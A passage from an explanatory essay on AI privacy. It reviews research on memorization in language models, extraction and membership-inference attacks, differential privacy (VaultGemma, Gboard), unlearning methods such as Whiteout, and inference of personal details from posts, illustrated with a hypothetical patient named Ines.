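However, a company may reject an effective safeguard because the company would pay for it while other people benefited. If Ines pays more for insurance because of something she told a chatbot, the loss does not appear in the chatbot company's accounts. She also cannot easily compare what rival companies do with her words, so competition gives them little reason to protect her. A safeguard that companies have not adopted may therefore be merely unprofitable rather than impracticable.

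We can tell whether privacy violations are avoidable by looking at cases where someone had a reason to prevent them. OpenAI exempts enterprise customers' data from training, which shows what is practical for customers with bargaining power. Apple could impose its permission prompt because it controls the iPhone. Some companies also sell chatbots that use confidential computing, which is meant to keep even the operator from reading conversations.

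Article 25 makes a similar distinction. It requires companies to take account of the "state of the art", which the EDPB places between scientific research and generally accepted practice. A measure must be on the market, but competitors need not have adopted it widely. This answers the critics if at least one supplier offers a working safeguard. If none does, much of their reply still holds, and companies that never develop a safeguard may escape the duty to use it. Even when a safeguard is on the market, its cost in a free service with a billion users may be unclear.

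### Where the two positions part

Seven questions separate the two positions. The last two are partly legal, but their answers also depend on how the systems work.

1. Does a model have to memorize some of its training data to perform well, or can developers prevent this without making it worse?
2. Can developers train a capable model while strictly limiting what it learns about any one person, and what does that cost?
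3. Can they stop a model from inferring things people never disclosed, without losing the abilities that make it useful?
4. Do assistants and agents have to process private messages and files in a form that the operator could read?
5. How much of the data that chatbot companies collect does the service need, and how much do they keep for other reasons?
6. Does a trained model itself contain personal data, so that people can demand correction or erasure?
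7. May companies train on personal data without consent, and could they build comparable models if they had to ask?

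## Must a model memorize its training data?

Training is meant to teach a model general patterns, but KC and colleagues report a growing view that memorization is intrinsic to large models rather than a sign of careless work. If so, engineers cannot remove it without making the models worse, and part of the privacy problem is structural. Several theorems support this view for some kinds of data, but measurements suggest that most phone numbers and email addresses are not of those kinds.

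### Examples that occur only once

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers an explanation for a puzzle. Image and text classifiers often label 95% to 100% of their training examples correctly but only 50% to 80% of new ones. They can even learn labels that researchers have assigned at random, where there is no pattern to find. The traditional theory treats such close fitting as a fault, yet the most accurate classifiers do it. Feldman's argument runs as follows:

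1. A category such as "bird" contains many kinds of example, such as different species photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare. This is the "long tail".
2. In a dataset of n examples, many of the rare kinds therefore occur exactly once.
3. Often nothing else in the data reveals the right label for such a kind. The model can then label later examples of it correctly only if it has retained the label of the one it saw.
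4. Some of these kinds are so rare that they will hardly ever come up again. Others make up about 1/n of future cases each, and together they have a real effect on accuracy.
5. A single example looks the same in both cases. To get the useful ones right, the model has to retain the useless ones too.

Feldman measures how far a model has memorized the label of an example by comparing training with and without it:

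memorization = P(right label, trained with the example) − P(right label, trained without it)

A value near 1 means the model predicts the label correctly only because it was trained on that example. A value near 0 can mean it would have predicted the label correctly from the rest of the data.

The theorem can also be used to calculate how much a model's error increases if it doesn't memorize. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A model that fails to fit them has an error rate on new cases about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible model. If there were ten equally common labels, the best possible model's error rate would be about 15%.

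A medical dataset might include only one patient with a particular combination of symptoms and diagnosis. If the model retains nothing from her record, it will probably misdiagnose the next patient like her.

### Details that turn out not to matter

In Feldman's argument, the model has to retain only a label, such as a diagnosis. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) shows that it may also have to retain much of the rest of the record.

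One of their problems can be put in medical terms. Each patient's record consists of d yes-or-no answers. A disease fixes the answers to a few of the questions, and the other answers are random. If many patients in the data have the disease, the fixed answers stand out because all those patients share them. If only one patient has it, nothing shows which of her answers came from the disease. To recognize the next case, the model has to retain a large share of her answers, most of them irrelevant.

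Brown and colleagues prove that when many kinds of example occur only once, any method with close to the lowest possible error must retain an amount of information proportional to n × d, the size of the whole dataset. In another of their problems, a simplified version of language models' word prediction, the model must retain nearly everything about a large subset of the examples. These results hold for every training method and every type of model. Brown and colleagues point out that the examples a model must retain, unique records from small groups, are also the most likely to be sensitive.

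However, the argument depends on the training method being unable to tell useful details from irrelevant ones. A developer can often tell them apart before training. For example, Ines's phone number will not help anyone diagnose another patient.

### More examples, less memorization

Brown and colleagues' main results concern kinds of example that occur once. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, work out what happens when there are more examples of each kind. They measure "excess memorization", the number of bits a model would reveal about its particular training examples to someone who already knew the true distribution behind the data. This leaves out the general patterns that a model legitimately learns. Formally, it is the mutual information between the model and the training data, given the distribution.

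In their simplest problem, each example is a list of d measurements, and the model must decide whether a new example belongs to a certain cluster or is just background noise. Two members of the cluster resemble each other only very slightly in any one measurement, so the model has to compare a great many. If it has seen only one member, it must retain nearly all of that member's measurements, noise included. If it has seen n members, it can average them, which cancels some of the noise, and fewer measurements are enough. For any model that does clearly better than guessing,

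excess memorization ≥ c × d/n,

where c is a constant that does not depend on d or n.

If d = 10,000 and we ignore the constant, a model that learns the cluster from one example must retain about 10,000 bits about that example. With 100 examples, the minimum falls to about 100 bits in total, or an average of one bit per example. A simple method, averaging the examples and keeping only about d/n of the measurements, comes close to this minimum, but the proof covers it only up to roughly √d examples, which is 100 here. In a similar problem with yes-or-no measurements, excess memorization can fall almost to zero after about √d × log d examples, or roughly 900.

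A model therefore has little need to memorize examples of common kinds. More data reduces that need further, and in the cluster problem only more data does so without reducing accuracy. But a larger dataset usually also contains new rare examples.

### From the theorems to real models

All these theorems give the minimum amount of memorization required in simplified problems. Feldman and colleagues connect them to language models by noting that choosing the next word is a kind of classification. Language models also represent passages as lists of numbers, with similar passages close together, so an unusual topic forms a small cluster. These similarities make it plausible that language models face the same trade-off, but a model might still memorize far more than accuracy requires, and the surplus would be an implementation failure.

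Brown and colleagues assume that kinds of example are unrelated, which they call a significant simplification for language. A model trained on text about many cancers can infer a good deal about one that appears only once in its data. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without the assumption.

The retained bits also need not be personal. They could record a typing error or an odd turn of phrase. Nor do the theorems show that anyone can get the bits out, because mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could deduce from the model. (Brown and colleagues did recover training examples from simple neural networks, but on artificial data.)

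### What researchers have extracted

Language models have reproduced personal information. KC and colleagues note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could output people's contact details word for word. Feldman and colleagues cite an attack that extracted text, including personal addresses, from the model that ran ChatGPT in 2023. The attack's inventors estimated that at least 0.852% of the model's training data could be extracted. That model is now several generations old, so the percentage is mainly of historical interest.

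*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the extraction of long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models. A few attempts recovered nearly the whole book, but most yielded 10% of the text or less. Famous books are also copied and quoted many times on the web, whereas Ines's post may appear only once.

Recent results on personal data seem to conflict. *On the Privacy of LLMs* describes a test of GPT-J, an older open model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an empty email to complete. On average, its output contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails.

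Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, found much less memorization. They tested three open models in 32 languages, prompting them with passages that came just before an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model completed about 1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers correctly. In most of these cases, the passage contained a strong clue, such as the name that formed the address or a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. When Luo and colleagues left out passages with such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similarly low rates for two small models of a newer type, which reproduced few email addresses and no phone numbers.

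Repetition may explain part of the difference, since a company's mailboxes contain the same addresses over and over. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added biographies and other texts to the training data of several models, including some texts once and others as often as 256 times. Models memorized a text less when it appeared the same number of times in a larger training set. They could also forget a text that appeared only early in training. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger training set and placing it early in training.

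Both measures should reduce performance only slightly, but dilution works against data minimization because it protects each person by collecting text from more people. Repetition also doesn't fully explain memorization. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) covers fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further on a smaller, specialized dataset. In these models, the frequency of a personal detail was a poor predictor of whether the model memorized it.

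### Telling memorization from a good guess

Many email addresses consist of a first name, a surname and a well-known provider. If a model produces a person's address after their name, it may have memorized the address or just followed the usual format. Even an exact match with the training data does not prove memorization. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". That sentence may well be in the training data, but the model could have produced it without memorizing it, because John Doe is a common placeholder name.

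The most direct solution is to measure counterfactual memorization. Researchers train some models with the passage and others without it, then compare how well the two groups predict it. Feldman's definition uses the same comparison. If both groups do equally well, the passage made no difference. A full test needs at least one newly trained model for each passage, which is too expensive for anyone to do with a large commercial model.

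Tiwari and colleagues propose a cheaper measure that needs only the finished model. They split a passage into a beginning p and an ending s, and calculate

P(s | p) / P(s).

This ratio divides the probability that the model produces the ending after its true beginning by the average probability that it does so after thousands of other beginnings drawn at random from the training data. "John Doe" is fairly likely after many beginnings, so its ratio is low. The name Leon Jaworski after the words "special prosecutor" scored only 3, while a fragment that a web search found in just one place scored 4,052.

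In the largest models tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that an older method counted as memorized were merely common. In a small trial with 50 passages, the new measure agreed fairly well with counterfactual memorization (a correlation of 0.71). But researchers must choose a cutoff for each model, and the method does not yet work reliably on models further trained as chatbots. It also covers only passages the researchers already know about, so an attacker could still find others.

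These corrections make some older estimates look too high. But many of the passages they remove contain the names of politicians, celebrities and countries, which raise few privacy concerns. And if a model guesses Ines's email address correctly, a stranger can still write to her. Preventing memorization would not solve that problem, because the model inferred the address.

### The people behind the averages

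Low average rates can also hide serious risks to a few people. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) examines membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attack relies on models often being slightly more confident about records they were trained on. Across seven medical datasets, it did little better than guessing on average but worked almost perfectly on a small number of patients.

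The risk grew with the size of the model. On a set of skin images, the attack succeeded almost perfectly for none of the patients when the model was small, but for one in ten when it was much larger. The larger model was also better at diagnosis. In emergency department records, cancer patients were 18% more common among the most exposed records than in the whole dataset, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among them. This is roughly what Feldman's argument predicts, since a model has to rely more on individual records when its training data contains few similar ones.

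Membership inference does not reveal the contents of a record, and the attacker usually needs to have part of the record already. But if a model was trained only on cancer patients' records, finding out that Ines's record was among them reveals that she had cancer.

Memorization can also harm patients without any attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) trained 200 models for each dataset, each on a random half of the patients. It then compared the about 100 models trained on a given patient's earlier records with the about 100 that were not. Training on a patient's earlier records could pull a model's later predictions about her toward her earlier state of health, in some cases by more than 70 percentage points. The effect was small on average, but it appeared even in some records made more than 25 years later.

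Models trained on patients' earlier records were more likely to miss a new condition when those patients returned. So training on a patient's records may help a model make predictions about similar patients but worsen its predictions about that patient. Hospitals cannot easily exclude these patients from AI diagnosis, because anonymizing the training data hides whose records it contains.

### Removing what the model does not need

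The theorems don't show how much memorization a developer can easily remove. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for fine-tuning, which often uses patient records, job applications or other private documents.

The first experiment used invented job applicants to test when memorization occurs. The model had to give each applicant's "portal number". When the number followed from a simple rule, the model learned the rule and memorized almost nothing, but when the rule was too hard to discover, it began to store the numbers one by one.

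In another test, 20 of the 2,000 training examples asked for a random "favorite number", which the model could learn only by memorizing it. The model memorized these numbers almost perfectly, but the usual measure of performance did not reveal the problem. Developers normally stop training when a model no longer improves on examples it has not seen. Here, the model kept improving on the ordinary examples for several more rounds, and it saw the 20 numbers again in each round.

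To prevent this, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split the data into two halves. They train a reference model on one half and the model they want to use on the other. For each word (strictly, each word fragment), they calculate

advantage = log P(word, main model) − log P(word, reference model).

A general pattern appears in both halves, so it raises both probabilities and leaves the advantage near zero. A detail from a single record raises only the first probability. Training penalizes the main model whenever its advantage exceeds a threshold, and nobody has to mark the sensitive words in advance.

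On student essays and clinical cases, this method brought memorization close to the level of a model that had never seen the data, with little loss of performance. It also removed most of the memorization of the 20 secret numbers with almost no effect on performance. But it needs somewhat more computing power, trains the main model on only half the data, and offers no formal guarantee. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also did not test it against an attacker who adapts to the defense.

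This does not contradict the theorems. In Feldman's argument, memorizing an example helps because a similar one may come up later. Ines's phone number does not help predict anyone else's, so a model loses nothing useful by forgetting it. Her diagnosis might help, but the penalty treats a phone number and a rare diagnosis alike if each appears in only one record. Any loss of accuracy could then fall mainly on people with rare conditions and barely affect the average over all cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes privacy methods that treat unusual but valid examples as noise. It argues that developers need to separate valid examples from noise, which is hard to do from a single example without outside knowledge.

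### Different grades for different data

Memorization of phone numbers, passwords and identity numbers is usually an accidental violation, since developers do not intend it and the model does not need it. Developers can remove many of these details before training because their formats are easy to recognize, and the fine-tuning results suggest that they can suppress much of the rest with little downside. A company whose chatbot recites a private person's phone number has therefore probably failed at implementation.

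Some memorization is necessary, because a general-purpose chatbot needs facts about public figures, but few would call that a violation.

Memorizing rare but informative records violates privacy. A developer can limit it, but the model may then become less accurate for people who have unusual illnesses or belong to groups underrepresented in the data. These people also face the greatest privacy risk, so protecting their privacy can conflict with serving them well. More data about similar people would help, but for a very rare disease there may be no more to collect.

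Ines's forum post contains both kinds of data. The model loses little without her name and email address, but her account of an unusual symptom could help it answer another patient. The more unusual the symptom, the more easily someone who knows her could recognize her from it.

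## Can a model be trained without learning about individuals, and at what cost?

To keep Ines's details out of a model, a developer usually has to guess which of them are sensitive. Differential privacy removes the need to guess by limiting how much any single record can change the finished model. A mathematical proof backs that limit, which most other protections lack. How much differential privacy hurts performance depends heavily on what the model is for. Google uses it in its phone keyboard, but a general language model trained this way from scratch performs far below ordinary models of its size.

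### A limit on what one record can change

Imagine training a model on a dataset D, and then again on D′, which is the same except that one record is missing. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. The training method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(D produces a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(D′ produces a model in S) + δ,

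and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The privacy budget ε sets how far the two probabilities may differ, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The other number, δ, is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit, and the examples below ignore it.

Suppose ε = 2 and an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the developer trained on Ines's record. What the insurer learns from the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.4. That would make them 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%. An insurer that started at 50% could reach 88%. Many experiments use ε = 8, at which a 1% suspicion could rise to 97% in the worst case.

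*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that no later calculation can weaken a differential privacy guarantee unless it uses the original data again, so the insurer can't get around the guarantee with clever prompts. But the guarantee only covers what the model reveals because of Ines's record. If thousands of other patients' records show that a certain symptom often means a relapse, the model can still learn this and apply it to her.

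### Training with noise

In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of examples and works out how to adjust each parameter to predict them better. This set of adjustments is called the gradient. Private gradient descent changes the procedure as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it if it exceeds a fixed length. If the limit is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. However strange an example is, its pull on the model stays within the limit.
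3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise, scaled to the limit.
4. Divide by the number of examples in the batch and adjust the parameters.
5. Calculate how much of the privacy budget the training has used so far, and stop before the total exceeds ε.

Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, write the result of one step as

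(1/B) × Σ cᵢgᵢ + (σ/B) × N(0, I),

where B is the number of examples, gᵢ is the gradient of example i, cᵢ is the factor that shrinks it, σ is the noise level and N(0, I) is random noise from a bell curve.

A pattern that appears in thousands of examples pulls the parameters the same way thousands of times, which outweighs the noise, while a detail that appears once is lost in it. Larger batches help because the useful pulls add up while the amount of noise stays the same. Larger models are harder to train this way because the noise affects every parameter independently, whereas the useful signal is concentrated in a few directions. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, making each layer four times as wide roughly doubles the noise relative to the signal. They stress that training can still work when the noise is stronger than the signal, and offer a way to tune a small model and transfer the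 settings to a large one.

### One person in many records

The guarantee protects a single record, but a person may appear in many. Suppose other patients quoted Ines's post and she wrote several more, so that ten records concern her. The budgets add up, so ε for all ten is 20. The guarantee then offers almost no protection, because the insurer's odds could grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, which would turn a suspicion of 1% into near certainty.

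A model may reveal very little even when the formal limit is too weak to be meaningful. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, each appearing between one and 50 times. When prompted with the text just before each detail, two of the models trained without protection revealed at least half of the details that appeared ten times. Clipping without noise delayed the leaks but did not reliably prevent them. Private training at ε = 5 stopped them all, even for details that appeared 50 times, where the formal limit would be a meaningless ε = 250. This is encouraging, but the attacks were fairly simple, so it does not guarantee that stronger ones would fail.

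A developer can give Ines a real guarantee by treating everything about her as one record. Google's announcement *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) recommends protecting whole users where it is clear which data belongs to whom. This is easy to tell on a phone, which usually has one owner. Web text isn't sorted by person, so a company would have to work out which pages are about Ines, much as a data broker would.

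### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is the most ambitious attempt at private training so far. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as its ordinary Gemma 2 models. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. That is about 750 words, so Ines's post would probably fit into one sequence. But Google deliberately repeated some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. If her post were repeated seven times, the combined limit would be ε = 14.

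To test for memorization, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed for small differences. All the ordinary Gemma models had memorized a detectable amount, although the newer ones had memorized less. Changes in design and training explain that decline, so developers can reduce memorization without differential privacy. But VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 methods, so its result is probably due to the private training.

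The loss of ability was large. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019. Higher scores are better.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
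| Social IQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

VaultGemma fell furthest behind Gemma 3 on TriviaQA, which tests individual facts, as we would expect from the theorems on memorization. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That may be slightly generous, because GPT-2, then six years old, did better than VaultGemma on HellaSwag. But Gemma 3 also benefits from newer training methods, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between it and VaultGemma.

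Private training also favors small models. Sinha and McKenna advise developers to train a much smaller model than they otherwise would, on much larger batches. VaultGemma needed batches of about 518,000 sequences and ran on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. Since then, nobody appears to have published a larger language model trained privately from scratch. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, think mainstream developers are unlikely to adopt private training. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot could protect all its training text this way, but with current methods the chatbot would be much worse.

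### Private training and false statements

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether privately trained models leave out facts they have not learned or make something up instead. They fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, mostly products that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. Several articles covered overlapping subjects, such as the company DeepSeek and its chatbot, so that even a privately trained model had a chance to learn about those subjects.

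The researchers then gave the model a title and had it write the article. Software split the result into single claims and checked each one against the real article. On the AI topics, the average share of supported claims fell as the budget tightened:

- 37.7% with no privacy protection
- 33.8% at ε = 16
- 31.6% at ε = 8

GPT-J scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about the new topics, but it still produced articles about them. On science topics, some of which were probably in the model's earlier training data, the score fell only from 56.1% to about 53.5%.

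These differences are modest, and the drop at ε = 16 on AI topics was not statistically significant. The software's ratings are also imperfect. Five computer science students rated a sample of the claims and agreed fairly well with one another, but their agreement with the software on whether the real article supported a claim was only weak to moderate. They found the same trend, but stronger. Among the better articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16.

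VaultGemma had the same problem. It scored 39.5% on the science topics, while a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data but twice as large scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it was released before the articles were written.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They also tested how often a fact must appear before a model learns it, using invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country. Without differential privacy, GPT-2 could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in total. The experiment was small, and the threshold will differ for a model trained on trillions of words. Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma can generally answer a question if many of its training sequences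 contain the relevant information.

Some of this drop in performance may be avoidable. Ramesh and colleagues did not try training the models to answer "I don't know" when they lacked a fact. A chatbot that looks facts up on the web also needs to store fewer of them, so a weak memory might matter less there than these scores suggest.

### Cleaning the data first

Most developers rely on less demanding measures, such as deduplication, which deletes repeated passages before training. Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated, so this prevents a good deal of memorization while removing little that the model needs. But it misses passages that are nearly the same, which can also cause memorization, and it can't help if ten pages describe Ines in different words.

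Filtering removes names, phone numbers and other identifiers. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild et al., 2026) shows that this may achieve little. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, generated 5,000 artificial patient records. They added 100 more that each mentioned a drug with a made-up name, and repeated some of these up to 64 times. Before fine-tuning models on the records, they ran them through OpenAI's tool for redacting personal information, released in April 2026. The tool replaced names and addresses but left the invented drug names, which are not identifiers. The fine-tuned models retained the drug names about as strongly as they did without filtering.

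Training with differential privacy at ε = 8 leaked much less, but the models became considerably worse at predicting new medical records. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' tests, differential privacy also removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues got a better balance by instructing a language model to rewrite each record, replacing rare details with plausible fictional ones and leaving common medical facts alone. This takes extra computing power and offers no formal privacy guarantee.

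Rewriting can also make the records of patients with rare conditions less useful. In one example, the rewriting model replaced the made-up drug with imatinib, a real cancer drug. If the original had been a real but rarely used drug, the change would have protected the patient's privacy by deleting what made her record informative and adding a false prescription.

### Federated learning and the phone keyboard

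Federated learning trains a model without collecting everyone's raw data in one place. A company sends the current model to people's phones. Each phone trains it on the owner's text and sends back only the changes to the parameters, which the company averages into a new model. Google began using the technique in Gboard, its Android keyboard, where the text people typed stayed on their phones (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*).

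But the changes to the parameters can reveal the text. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked the type of model that Gboard used to predict the next word. They recovered, with high accuracy, the words a user had typed, and largely recovered their order. Adding noise on the phone did not stop the attack. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that even if nobody can see an individual phone's changes, the finished model may have memorized some of the text. Federated learning limits who holds the raw data without limiting what the model retains.

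Google added differential privacy to Gboard to deal with this. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates Gboard's first formal privacy guarantees to 2022. A year later, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction had such guarantees, and Google required them for future launches.

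Google has since moved much of the work off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted data to Google's servers. Protected hardware holds the keys and releases the data only to programs that a fixed policy allows. Outsiders can check the privacy guarantee, which they could not do before. Daly and colleagues report that the new models train faster and are more accurate than the old ones, with smaller privacy budgets. Google improved both privacy and the product by giving up on-device training, which had looked like the more private choice.

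Differential privacy, which limits the influence of every record in the training data, suits keyboards unusually well. A keyboard's model can learn that "tomorrow" often follows "see you" from the huge number of people who type it, and it doesn't need anything that only one person has typed. If the model leaks users' messages, that is an implementation failure. Differential privacy does much more harm to a chatbot that must answer questions about minor historical figures or rare diseases.

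### Private fine-tuning on an ordinary model

A developer can also start from a model trained in the ordinary way and apply differential privacy only to the sensitive data added later. The model can already write, so it has less to learn during the private stage. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) applies this approach to people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The method works on models with up to 32 billion parameters, 32 times the size of VaultGemma. It does so at a strict privacy budget of ε = 0.5 and adds hardly any training time. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the same approach to a model that completes programmers' code, so that a company can adapt the model to its own private software.

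Both tasks mainly teach a model preferences or habits. Ramesh and colleagues' results suggest that private fine-tuning is less effective at teaching new facts, although it did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge.

Private fine-tuning leaves the original training data unprotected. A hospital could privately fine-tune a chatbot on its patients' files and soundly guarantee the privacy of Ines's file, while the underlying model still contained her forum post. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still promotes private fine-tuning to businesses, but with the narrower aim of protecting the data they add. That aim is reasonable for the hospital, which is responsible for its own files and did not scrape the forum.

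### Removing data after training

If a trained model can output a person's address, the most reliable fix is to delete the address from the data and retrain the model, but no company will do that for every request. Unlearning methods are meant to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. One common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, which makes the model worse at predicting it. Another trains the model to refuse to answer.

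Ha and colleagues review evidence that such unlearning methods often hide the information without removing it. People have recovered supposedly forgotten text by rephrasing the question or by training the model a little further on related examples. Sometimes storing the parameters less precisely, as developers routinely do to save memory, was enough to bring the text back. Unlearning probably suppresses the usual ways of retrieving the information but leaves most of its traces in the parameters. These methods are therefore a poor way to honor a legal request for erasure, particularly if anyone can download the model.

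Unlearning can also damage a model, because unrelated facts share the same parameters. In Ha and colleagues' tests, reverse training cut one small model's score on a test of physical common sense from 71% to 32%, and training it to refuse cut the score to 2%. After a third method, another model answered with strings of dates such as "October01November01". These comparisons are somewhat harsh because Ha and colleagues pushed each method until it fully hid the targeted details, and they left out the extra training data developers often use to preserve a model's other abilities.

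Their own method, Whiteout, overwrites a personal detail with a false one:

1. Choose a false value, such as a plausible address that does not exist.
2. Have the model write about ten varied sentences that state the false value as fact.
3. Fine-tune the model on those sentences in the ordinary way.

In tests on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the true detail never appeared in the output again. This held even when the researchers told the model its answer was wrong, stored its parameters less precisely, or retrained it on other people's true details. Overwriting 500 details barely changed the models' scores on standard tests. Protecting one detail on GPT-4o mini cost about 14 cents. So far, only Whiteout's inventors have tested it against attacks, and earlier unlearning methods also looked better before other researchers tried to break them.

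Whiteout covers only birthdays, email addresses and home addresses, for which a false answer does little harm. Replacing Ines's cancer with another illness would be much worse, since someone might act on the false information. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that the technique could also help people plant lies. It also doesn't stop a chatbot from finding the true address by searching the web, because Ha and colleagues assume that someone has already removed it from there.

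Ha and colleagues motivate Whiteout with a test of Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta. They asked it for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, including actors, athletes, politicians and federal judges. It always gave an exact birthday, and it gave a consistent email address 58% of the time and a consistent home address 54% of the time. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and Ha and colleagues don't report how many of the addresses were real. In their later experiments, they had to plant artificial emails and addresses in the models, because the models' own answers varied or made no sense.

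The test provides even less evidence about private people. An actor's birthday appears on many web pages, while Ines's may appear on one or none. The models in Luo and colleagues' tests rarely completed contact details without a strong clue, so there may be nothing about most people for Whiteout to overwrite.

If Ines is an exception, she would first have to find out that a model can recite her address, then prove who she is and give the correct address to whoever verifies the request. The company would have to repeat the treatment whenever it trained a new model on the same data, and every other company that had scraped the address would have to do the same. Filtering out home addresses before training would be simpler for each company.

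## Can a model be kept from inferring what people did not disclose?

Even if every AI company filtered out Ines's forum post before training, and nothing else in the training data mentioned her illness, a chatbot could still work out that she had been seriously ill if someone gave it other things she has written. It would combine them with what it learned in training about illness and treatment in general.

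Private training does not prevent this, because a model can still learn general patterns from other patients and apply them to Ines. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, call learning about one person's record from other people's "non-independent reasoning". They point out that differential privacy rests on the assumption that this is not a violation, and they investigate how much it can reveal. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a response by several differential privacy experts to a paper on the 2020 US census, defends the assumption. If such inference were a violation, much of medical research would violate the privacy of people who never took part. But this defense fits general findings better than it fits a chatbot's answer to a question about Ines.

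### Guessing facts from ordinary posts

A person who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work has probably revealed their city, since drivers make this turn mainly in Melbourne. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, drew that conclusion in an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first comprehensive study of how language models infer personal details from text.

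Staab and colleagues collected the comments of 520 Reddit users and spent about 112 hours recording what they could infer about each writer's age, sex, education and five other attributes. GPT-4 then read the comments and gave the same answer as the researchers 85.5% of the time. It matched them on 86.2% of locations, 71.6% of occupations and 62.5% of incomes, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The researchers found almost no sign that the models had memorized the comments.

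These scores measure agreement with careful readers, who may have been wrong, and cover only facts the readers were fairly certain of. The readers identified 1,066 such facts, or about two per user out of a possible eight, even though the comments came from forums where people often mention personal details. So the result does not mean that a model can infer 85% of a stranger's personal details.

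Newer systems score about the same. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% on one collection of profiles and 84.6% on another. Its system also cites the posts behind each guess, which could help people decide what to delete. The larger change since 2023 is that models can often name the writer as well as describe her.

### From a description to a name

A few facts are often enough to single someone out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that zip code, birth date and gender together identify 87% of people in the United States. It also tests whether language models can work out a person's name from their posts.

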